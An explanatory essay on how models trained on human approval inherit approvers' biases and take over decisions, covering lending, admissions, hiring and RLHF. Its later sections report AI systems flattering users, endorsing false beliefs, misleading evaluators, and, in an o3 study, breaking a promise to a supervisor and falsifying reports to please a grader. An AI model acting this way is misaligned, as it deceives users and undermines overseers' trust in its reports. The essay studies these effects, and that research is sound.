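# Learning from human approval and rejection: how automated systems take on approvers' biases and authority

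## How approve-or-reject decisions become training data

Many automated decision systems learn from records of people saying yes or no. A lender keeps files on the loans its staff granted and refused, and a software company keeps logs of the suggestions its users accepted. Engineers use these records to build a model, a program that takes the details of a new case and predicts what the people would have decided. The method is attractive because ordinary work already produces the records.

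Training a model on records of approve-or-reject decisions also raises two concerns. The first is bias transfer, in which the model may learn a prejudice or mistaken habit shared by the approvers, the people who made those decisions. The second is authority shift, in which the model's advice may determine a growing share of outcomes even though a person still signs every decision.

### The approval cycle

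The cycle starts when a case arrives, such as a loan application. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an Asian platform for small loans, about $450 on average, where applicants submitted their age, gender, income and a copy of their identity card. The platform assigned each application to a randomly chosen employee, who judged whether the loan would make money and then approved or rejected it. Between January 2015 and September 2017, the staff handled 311,200 applications and approved 43.68% of them. They used no algorithm, although the company was considering one.

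The decision is then recorded. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, illustrates what a full record contains. Earnest denies the office's allegations but agreed to keep, for every applicant, the model's inputs and prediction, how staff used the prediction, whether they approved the loan and at what price, and whether the borrower later fell behind on payments.

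A model's inputs, such as an applicant's income or type of degree, are called features. The label is the answer the model should learn to give. A lender can use an approval label, the recorded yes or no, or an outcome label, such as whether the borrower repaid. Outcome labels are missing for rejected applicants, since nobody finds out whether they would have repaid, and this is called the selective labels problem.

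Training fits the model to the labels. In a simple scoring model, every feature has a weight. The program multiplies the applicant's features by their weights, adds the results into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability of approval, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. The weights are arbitrary at the start, so the predictions are poor. The training software compares the predictions with the labels of thousands of past cases and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, until further changes stop helping. Larger models have many more weights and a more complicated formula, but they are trained on the same principle. The software never checks whether the approvers were right, because their decisions serve as the correct answers.

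A model may still use information about a sensitive feature that was left out of its training records, because other features can act as proxies, meaning that they carry much of the same information. Until September 2017, Earnest's scoring of refinancing applicants included the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. The Attorney General's Office alleges that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest's staff had picked that feature and its weight by hand, but a trained model can find a proxy without anyone picking it, whenever the proxy helps to predict the labels.

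The trained model is then used to make decisions or to advise the people who make them. Earnest used its model's score as a recommendation on whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate, though until 2018 underwriters could in practice override it at their discretion. When the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced its settlement with Earnest, it said the company had trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The office also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, wholly or partly to replicate its earlier decisions on refinancing applicants.

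Finally, the results become part of the records. This takes months in lending, but it can be much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Their company, Cursor, releases a new version of the model to users, collects their acceptances and rejections, and has the data ready for the next round of training within two hours. The process is a retraining loop because each batch of records contains decisions that an earlier version of the model helped to shape.

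### Three settings

The oldest use of approve-or-reject decisions as training data is in screening people. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts how a British medical school with too many applicants built a program to sort them in the 1980s. The school trained it on admission files from earlier years, using the applicants' characteristics as features and admission as the label. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) notes that hiring algorithms also commonly use the human decision as the label. Visa and credit decisions are other examples. In all these cases, the approver judges someone else, and the applicant suffers most of the harm from a wrong rejection.

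When a language model generates text or computer code, a user or a paid rater marks the result as good or bad. Users often do this without thinking of it as a rating. GitHub, which makes the Copilot coding assistant, announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train its models on data from individual subscribers unless they opted out. The data include the outputs that users accepted or modified, as well as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Often there is no later outcome, comparable to a loan repayment, to check the rating against, so the rating itself has to serve as the measure of quality.

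The newest setting is software agents' requests for permission. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks such as booking a flight or changing a code base, and it may ask its user before it shares data or runs a command. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used such answers as training data. They asked 205 people 20 permission questions each in a simulated assistant. Their model, which combined a person's own past answers with those of similar people, predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Without any of the person's own past answers, it reached 66.9%, and adding answers to only one to four queries improved that by 10.8%. Approvers in this setting protect their own interests, but they must decide quickly and many times a day.

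### Noise and shared bias

Approvers make two kinds of errors, and the difference affects what a model can learn from their decisions. Noise is inconsistency unrelated to the merits of a case. Shared bias is an error that approvers make in the same direction.

Suppose that 200 people apply for loans, 100 of them salaried and 100 freelance, and that all 200 would repay. Hurried underwriters mistakenly reject one file in ten at random, so each group loses about ten applicants, and on another day it would lose a different ten. If three underwriters read every file independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, because at least two of them have to make this mistake on the same file. Now suppose that every underwriter also distrusts freelancers who changed clients during the year, and rejects all 20 who did. A majority vote would still reject those 20, however many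 underwriters read each file.

A model trained on thousands of such files largely averages out random mistakes, much as a large panel would, because those mistakes follow no pattern in the features. The distrust of freelancers who changed clients does follow a pattern, so the model can easily learn it.

Real approvers show both noise and bias. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest's underwriters sometimes gave different outcomes to two applicants in similar financial circumstances, which is noise. At the Asian lender, Hu and colleagues found a shared bias in favor of women. Women there also repaid more reliably, so a higher approval rate for them would not have proved bias. The researchers therefore built a statistical model of the evaluators' decisions and estimated two components of the bias: too low an opinion of men's creditworthiness, which the evaluators corrected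 as they saw individual borrowers repay, and a preference for women, which persisted. In simulations, removing either one raised the lender's profit, which indicates that the evaluators were giving gender too much weight. The company had regularly trained them to apply consistent criteria, but such training reduces noise without correcting errors in the criteria themselves.

Shared errors also appear when people grant permissions to agents. Wu and colleagues found that participants shared data a task did not need far more often than they withheld data it did need. Participants overshared the name of a user's online workspace, which looks harmless, in 88.9% of instances. The researchers decided which data were necessary, so a participant who did not mind sharing an item had not made a mistake by her own standards. A model trained on these answers would still learn to share the workspace name.

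### Authority over cases and authority over rules

Control over decisions also comes in two forms. Case-level authority is the power to decide a single application. Rule-level authority is the power to set the terms for all applications: which features count, where the threshold lies, and who gets a review at all. An Earnest underwriter who overrode a score had case-level authority. Until June 2023, the company also had a rule that automatically denied applicants without at least a green card. Whoever wrote that rule had rule-level authority, and underwriters had no say in the cases it covered.

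In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on automated hiring, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts that managers and psychologists help to design the models that score candidates. But it does not count this as human involvement in the resulting decisions, because the design work is over long before any particular candidate applies. This seems right, since a person who sets the weights cannot notice that one applicant's career gap was a hospital stay.

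A company can exercise rule-level authority by choosing a single number, even when users decide every case. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of the reward used to train Cursor's model: 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Training therefore favors showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, the threshold the company chose.

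Approvers can also trade case-level authority for rule-level authority. In the permission study, participants could answer "yes, but ask me next time", which settles one case, or "yes, always share", which is a standing approval for a whole class of future actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on standing approvals in the company's coding agent, which asks permission before running commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands in advance. Nearly all of them had rules that permitted any command outright or came close to it in practice, for instance by allowing anything run through Python. These users exercised rule-level authority once, when they wrote the rule, and gave up most of their case-level authority by doing so.

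An underwriter who rejects a freelancer's application intends to decide only that case. When a system is trained on her decision, the rejection also helps set the rule for later applicants, although nobody asked her to set one and she may never learn that she did.

### Measuring an authority shift

Formal signatures do not show who settles outcomes, but a fairly simple comparison can. Some reviewers make blind decisions, that is, they decide before seeing the model's recommendation. Others see the recommendation first. The researcher counts how often each group's decisions differ from the model's and subtracts:

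authority shift = disagreement when blind − disagreement after seeing the advice

If blind reviewers disagree with the model on 15% of cases, and reviewers who see its advice disagree on 3%, the advice has changed the decision to match the model's in a net 12% or so of cases. This is the share of cases where advice led reviewers to agree with the model, minus any where it led them to disagree. The two sets of cases also have to be comparable, and the best way to ensure this is to assign cases to the two groups at random.

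Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomized trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk assessment tool recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge was shown the recommendation in a random subset of hearings. The tool scores the risk that an arrestee will miss court or commit a new crime. It doesn't copy past bail decisions, but the same method can measure the effect of any source of advice. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 hearings where the judge didn't see it, and in 24.5% of the 948 where the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore brought the judge's decision into line with it in about 5.6% of cases. The standard error was 2.0 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 2% and 10%.

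Organizations more often publish only the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Readers can learn almost nothing about authority from that rate alone. The first three rows of the table are invented, and the last is from the Dane County trial.

| Disagreement when blind | Override rate with advice shown | Settled by the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0% |
| 15% | 3% | 12% |
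| 40% | 3% | 37% |
| 30.1% | 24.5% | 5.6% |

A 3% override rate is possible both when reviewers would have agreed with the model anyway and when the model has taken over more than a third of the decisions. A judge who overrides a quarter of all recommendations may still be deferring to some extent. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the similar point that agreement with a system does not show how its advice influenced people or whether they were right.

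Published figures on how often people follow automated recommendations are hard to interpret. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have had good reason to trust the tool, or they may have stopped judging for themselves. The EDPS also describes Polish job centers where advisers could formally override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, so a low override rate there would have reflected the managers' instructions.

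Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to say no. But the company, which was promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts, also concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too.

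Having reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's advice would separate automatic deference from real agreement, but it would not show whether the shift in decisions did any harm. If the model was right in the 12% of cases where its advice determined the decision, the reviewers did well to follow it. Checking this requires outcome data, which is often missing because the decision itself affects which outcomes are observed (the selective labels problem).

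An average can also hide where the shift took place. In an ICO case study, a hiring manager reads the applications that a scoring tool has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. An average over all candidates may make her look attentive, even though the tool's score alone determined the outcome of every red application.

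## The view that trained systems inherit their approvers' bias

If a tool's score alone can get an application rejected, it matters a great deal what the designers built the score to match. Critics of these systems argue that a score built to match past approvals will carry the approvers' shared bias into every later case, even if nobody intends or notices it.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

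St George's, a medical school in London, automated part of its admissions in the 1980s. The school rejected about three quarters of applicants on their written applications alone and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so most applicants' chances depended on the initial screening. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors who did this screening, found it slow and hoped a computer would be faster and more consistent.

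IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and then wrote a program to mimic them. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that the program was modified until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. Both descriptions suggest that Franglen wrote the rules and tuned them by hand, although some later accounts say that the school trained the program on old admission files, as engineers would train a model today. He did tell colleagues that the rules came from data on earlier admissions, so he may have calculated some of the weights. How the weights were set makes little difference to the bias, because a person or a piece of software would stop adjusting them once the output matched the panel's decisions.

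In 1979 both the program and the human assessors evaluated the school's applicants. Their results agreed closely, and administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

The bias the program had copied came to light by chance in November 1986. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls walking past an office at St George's, where he was a senior lecturer, and seeing an administrator run applications through the program. He asked the administrator to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19, good enough for an interview. When he had the same applicant marked as female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection because higher scores were worse. IEEE Spectrum reports that the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated,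 found a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman. Together these penalties equal the 18-point difference between the scores Collier saw.

According to Lowry and Macpherson, the commission estimated in its February 1988 report that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. Only about a quarter of applicants got an interview, so 60 people correspond to roughly 12% of the interview places. A minister told the UK Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, 1988).

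Agreement with the panel was the wrong test because it treated the panel's decisions as correct. If Franglen had written an otherwise identical program that ignored sex and origin, it would have selected for interview up to 60 applicants a year whom the panel would have rejected. Each would have counted as an error, so the fairer program would have scored up to three percentage points lower. The test was also too coarse to reveal a problem. A program that disagrees with the panel on 5% of 2,000 applications produces 100 disagreements, and the overall figure doesn't show who those applicants are or whether the program accepted or rejected them.

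Collier's accidental test, which the school could have run in an afternoon in 1979, was much better. Changing only an applicant's sex and origin shows directly whether those features affect the score, and nobody needs to know which applicants would have made good doctors.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, which suggests that human selectors elsewhere may have been at least as prejudiced. Lowry and Macpherson find this "more worrying than reassuring", though they point out that such percentages mean little without knowing who applied.

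The program made the bias harder to challenge. Collier writes that William Evans, the junior administrator at the keyboard, raised concerns in 1984 and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. When staff later reviewed the program and asked why it gave weight to names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came from previous admissions and would have only a marginal effect. Those previous admissions were the source of the bias he was defending. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and once it screened every applicant, no assessor read the rejected files.

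### Why deleting sex and race is not enough

Removing sensitive features from the records may not remove the bias, because other features can act as proxies for them. The national application form used by St George's did not include race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Franglen's rules did this explicitly, but a trained model can pick up such proxies by itself. An invented example shows how much of the bias they bring back.

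Half of a company's applicants are women, and they are as qualified as the men, but its recruiters approved 60% of the men and only 40% of the women. Engineers delete the sex column and train a model on the recruiters' decisions. One in five women lists a women's sports club on her résumé, and no man does. The recruiters approved 40% of the applicants who list such a club and about 51% of everyone else, men and women together. The club has nothing to do with the job, but it helps predict the recruiters' decisions, so the model gives lower scores to applicants who list it.

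The general rule for this example is

predicted approval = 0.6 − 0.2 × P(woman, given the other features)

When the sports club is the only clue to sex, the model's average prediction is 51.1% for men and 48.9% for women, a gap of 2.2 points, or about a ninth of the recruiters' 20. Each further clue, such as a college, a first name or a career break, makes sex easier to infer and brings back more of the original gap. If the remaining features identified sex perfectly, the whole 20 points would return. Deleting the sex column therefore reduces the bias when the other features carry little information about sex, but modern hiring and credit files often carry a lot.

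Inside Higher Ed described a dispute over GRADE, a program that scored PhD applicants. Its creators said they had built it only to replicate what an admissions committee had been doing before 2013. When they included race and gender as features, the program gave both a weight of zero, and the creators took this as evidence that the committee's decisions had been neutral. Critics replied that the program might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that recommendation letters more often describe female students as "caring".

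The zero weights are some evidence that committee members did not mark women down simply for being women, since a gender column would normally have helped to predict their decisions if they had. But the creators' test could not detect a bias against applicants whose letters called them caring. That bias would be in the weight on the letter's wording, and adding a gender column would give the program no new information.

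Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a better-known example, and the AI Incident Database lists it as a similar case in *Incident 43*, its entry on St George's. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that it penalized résumés containing the word "women's". The engineers made the tool neutral to that word but had no guarantee that it would not use other clues to gender. Amazon has not published the labels it used, so the case is stronger evidence about proxies than about the recruiters' decisions.

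### How a language model learns what raters like

A screening model imitates its approvers directly. Chat models usually acquire their approvers' habits in two steps, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate program that scores any answer, and then train the chat model to produce answers with high scores.

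The standard formula for the reward model is

P(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

Here *r* is an answer's score, or reward, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the same curve that converts a loan applicant's score into a probability of approval. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. Conversely, if raters choose A with probability *P*, the gap in reward must be ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

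If raters see many pairs of equally correct answers and choose the more agreeable one 60% of the time, the reward model will score the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At this stage the reward model has copied the raters' mild preference without exaggerating it.

The exaggeration comes when engineers train the chat model on the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this step mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's view even when the view is wrong. Training usually pushes the chat model towards high rewards but penalizes it for moving too far from its original behavior. At the ideal end point of this training, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and β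 measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

If the agreeable and less agreeable answers start out equally likely, the odds in favor of the agreeable one become 1.5^β to 1. The table shows the result, with a weaker leaning of 55% for comparison.

| Strength of training (β) | Agreeable answers if raters lean 55% | Agreeable answers if raters lean 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
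| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The raters only mildly preferred the more agreeable answer, but the model almost always gives it. The raters chose the less agreeable answer 40% of the time, while at β = 10 the model gives it less than 2% of the time.

Engineers can also use a reward model without retraining the chat model, by generating several answers and showing the user only the one with the highest reward. If each candidate has an even chance of being agreeable and nothing else affects the reward, an agreeable answer wins unless every candidate is disagreeable. With ten candidates, an agreeable answer wins 99.9% of the time. The result doesn't depend on how strongly the raters prefer agreeable answers, so a 51% preference would do as much damage as a 60% one.

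Raters also care about other differences between answers, such as correctness. If they choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 80% of the time, correctness adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the reward, far more than the 0.41 for agreement. But if the question is so hard that they choose the correct answer only 55% of the time, correctness adds only 0.20. If the two effects add up, a wrong answer that agrees with the user then gets a higher reward than a right answer that doesn't, and a model trained hard on this reward will give the wrong one. The danger is therefore greatest on questions that raters find hard to judge, which are also the ones where they most need the model's help.

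Shapira and colleagues identify other conditions under which the amplification fails. If the original model almost never endorses a particular false belief, training has very little to amplify. A few strong objections can also outweigh many mild preferences, because the formula averages log-odds rather than votes. If raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 2% of the time in a tenth, the average reward across the ten slightly favors disagreement.

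### Do raters actually prefer agreement?

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), looked for the source of sycophancy in human preference data. It used part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset collected by Anthropic, and modeled which features of an answer predicted the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. A preference model trained on human choices also rewarded truthful answers, all else equal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts another early finding, that sycophancy tends to increase with model size.

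The newest measurements reflect less badly on the raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate from cases where it wasn't. They studied HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment, which collects the choices of annotators in five countries. An automated grader scored how agreeable each answer was. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The "leaving out ties" column is calculated from the published shares.

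| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| More agreeable, leaving out ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Gap where the user made a valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

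When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above. The comparison isn't exact, because the answers in these pairs were not equally correct, and raters who prefer agreement with a valid claim are judging correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that annotators generally reward flattery.

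They also note that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement earns approval in general. Agreement then becomes a feature that predicts approval, like the sports club on the résumé, and the model goes on using it where it has nothing to do with merit. Voters in Chatbot Arena also leaned towards agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims, where a user most needs to hear an objection, than on valid factual ones.

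### What happens after training on approval

To test whether reward models inherit this bias, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In some, for instance, the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistaken belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the mistake earned a higher average reward.

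They then had a chat model produce several candidate answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favored the mistake and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, and it also shows that training on human preferences makes models more truthful on many questions. The chat model was more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than before.

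Human approval of a model's work can rise while its quality barely changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one answering questions about long passages and one writing programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments. After RLHF, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers. On the reading task with a reward model built for it, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before RLHF.

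Researchers cited this result widely, but it no longer deserves much weight. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found what they call major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that the model usually could not have worked out the right answer. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The study still shows that a reward based on the original evaluators' approval would have been a poor guide to correctness, because even before RLHF they accepted more than 40% of the wrong reading answers they saw.

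A stronger case comes from ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days and said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

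OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account of the update, which had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said better use of memory and fresher data may also have contributed. The company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

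OpenAI repeated the mistake made at St George's when it tested the update, because it relied heavily on user ratings, which had also been part of the training. Before the launch, it gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its own expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that specifically measured sycophancy, and it went with the users. If users share a weakness for flattery, a model that has learned to exploit it will get better ratings than one that hasn't.

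Thumbs-up ratings may be especially prone to this problem because users rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not yet tested, that a person with a mistaken belief will prefer the answer that confirms it, whereas an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings, which are the cheapest approval labels to collect, are also among the most biased.

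### When the model learns to follow the approver

Besides inheriting a fixed habit from people, a model might learn something more general, which is to work out what the approver rewards and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. The approver was a grader, an automated process that scores the model's work.

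A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To distinguish these motives, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version and trained them on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, numbering in the thousands. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the work.

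| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed the company's leaders wanted the opposite. The researchers found the same pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model became more likely during training to follow the grader over users or leadership, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

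The grader in this experiment was software, so the model did not take on any human prejudice. The experiment still matters to the inheritance view because a model that follows its approver's preferences will adopt whatever faults those preferences have, including faults that nobody has noticed and that never appeared in a particular training example. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of them. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why the results early and late in the same run were so different.

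### Better raters and written principles

A developer who accepts all of this might conclude that the solution is to find better approvers. The Commission for Racial Equality took a similar view in 1988, when it recommended training everyone involved in selection to recognize discrimination and never leaving one person in sole charge of any stage. There is good evidence that the choice of raters matters. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators across countries to capture diverse values, the leaning towards agreement almost disappeared, and it reversed on invalid moral claims.

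*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It argues that asking which of two answers is better reduces a rater's complicated judgment to a single choice, that raters still favor agreement with the user because it looks like quality, and that no amount of preference data can therefore remove sycophancy. The paper is right that more data from the same raters would not help, since it would only measure the same bias more precisely. But it goes too far in blaming the structure of comparisons, because Community Alignment's annotators also chose between answers, and their choices showed very little sycophancy. Who the raters are, which questions they see and what they believe they are judging all seem to matter.

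Better raters solve only part of the problem. They remove the biases that a developer knows about and has recruited against. The Asian lender trained its staff to apply consistent criteria, but they still shared a preference for women. Careful raters are also slow and expensive, while people the developer did not choose give thumbs-up ratings for free. Even careful raters cannot reliably reward correct answers to questions they cannot check.

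The other proposal is to replace raters' tastes with written principles, which an AI judge applies. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because rules need not inherit the annotators' bias. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the company used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the principles, so the training could reintroduce the users' bias.

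Giving an AI judge the principles directly avoids that problem but can create a similar one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. They also produced criteria favoring the opposite of each value, then trained a small model against each set. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the values and their opposites had grown from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3 points, and was still growing.

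These effects are modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Written principles therefore don't necessarily produce sycophancy, and developers who write them carefully can probably avoid most of it. They still have to watch for other sources, such as information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

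A developer can also correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic, while leaving the rest of the reward alone. The developer needs a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief, which is hard when the endorsement is only implied. The developer also has to know which bias to correct, because a penalty on agreement doesn't address biases that nobody has thought to measure.

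Written criteria at least let people look for such biases before training starts. In the Meta experiment, one criterion, written for the value of social harmony, required the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Any attentive reviewer could have removed it. But the penalties at St George's were also written in the code, and Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong.

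## The view that a model of the approvers can judge better than they do

Psychologists who studied expert judgment in the 1960s found that a simple model of an expert's past judgments, applied to new cases, often gives more accurate answers than the expert does. If the same is true of loan officers and admissions panels, an organization could improve its decisions by training a model on its old ones, even with no record of how the cases turned out. Critics, by contrast, see this copying of approvers as the source of the trouble.

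### Replacing a judge with a model

Researchers call this practice judgmental bootstrapping. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) credits the psychologist Robyn Dawes with the name, which suggests that forecasters can lift themselves by their own bootstraps. An analyst describes each case with a few numbers, such as test scores, and asks a judge to rate it. A regression, which is a simple kind of training, finds the weights on those numbers that best reproduce the ratings. The weighted sum then replaces the judge. The ratings correspond to approval labels, though they are usually on a scale rather than yes or no.

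*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) explains why a model of a judge might be more accurate than the judge. Its example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who estimates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide and only occasionally learns what happened. The psychologist has learned something useful from experience, but also gets tired, bored and distracted, and might rate the same caller differently on another day. This noise can only make the ratings less accurate. A weighted sum fitted to the psychologist's ratings always gives the same answer for the same facts, so it keeps the psychologist's general strategy and removes the noise.

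The model also loses some of the psychologist's insights. Suppose the psychologist has noticed that living alone matters only for callers who have a weapon. A plain weighted sum adds the same amount for living alone in every case, so it cannot express that. A model beats the person it copies only if removing the noise in their judgments improves accuracy more than losing such insights reduces it.

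### When the copy is more accurate

Goldberg turned this trade-off into a formula. He measured accuracy by the correlation between the ratings and the truth, which is 0 for useless ratings and 1 for perfect ones. The derivation starts by splitting the judge's ratings into two parts: the part that a weighted sum of the features reproduces, and the remainder. It splits the true outcomes in the same way, using the weights that predict them best. Four numbers then describe the situation:

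- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. An inconsistent judge has a low *R*ₛ.
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the true outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It is the highest accuracy that any weighted sum of these features can reach.
- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weights the features correctly.
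- *C* is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the judge's departures from a weighted sum tend to be in the right direction.

If the ratings are put on a scale where their total spread is 1, the weighted sum accounts for a spread of *R*ₛ and the remainder for √(1 − *R*ₛ²), because the squares must add up to 1. The same holds for the outcomes with *R*ₑ. Regression guarantees that neither weighted sum is correlated with either remainder. The judge's accuracy therefore has only two sources, the match between the weighted sums and the match between the remainders:

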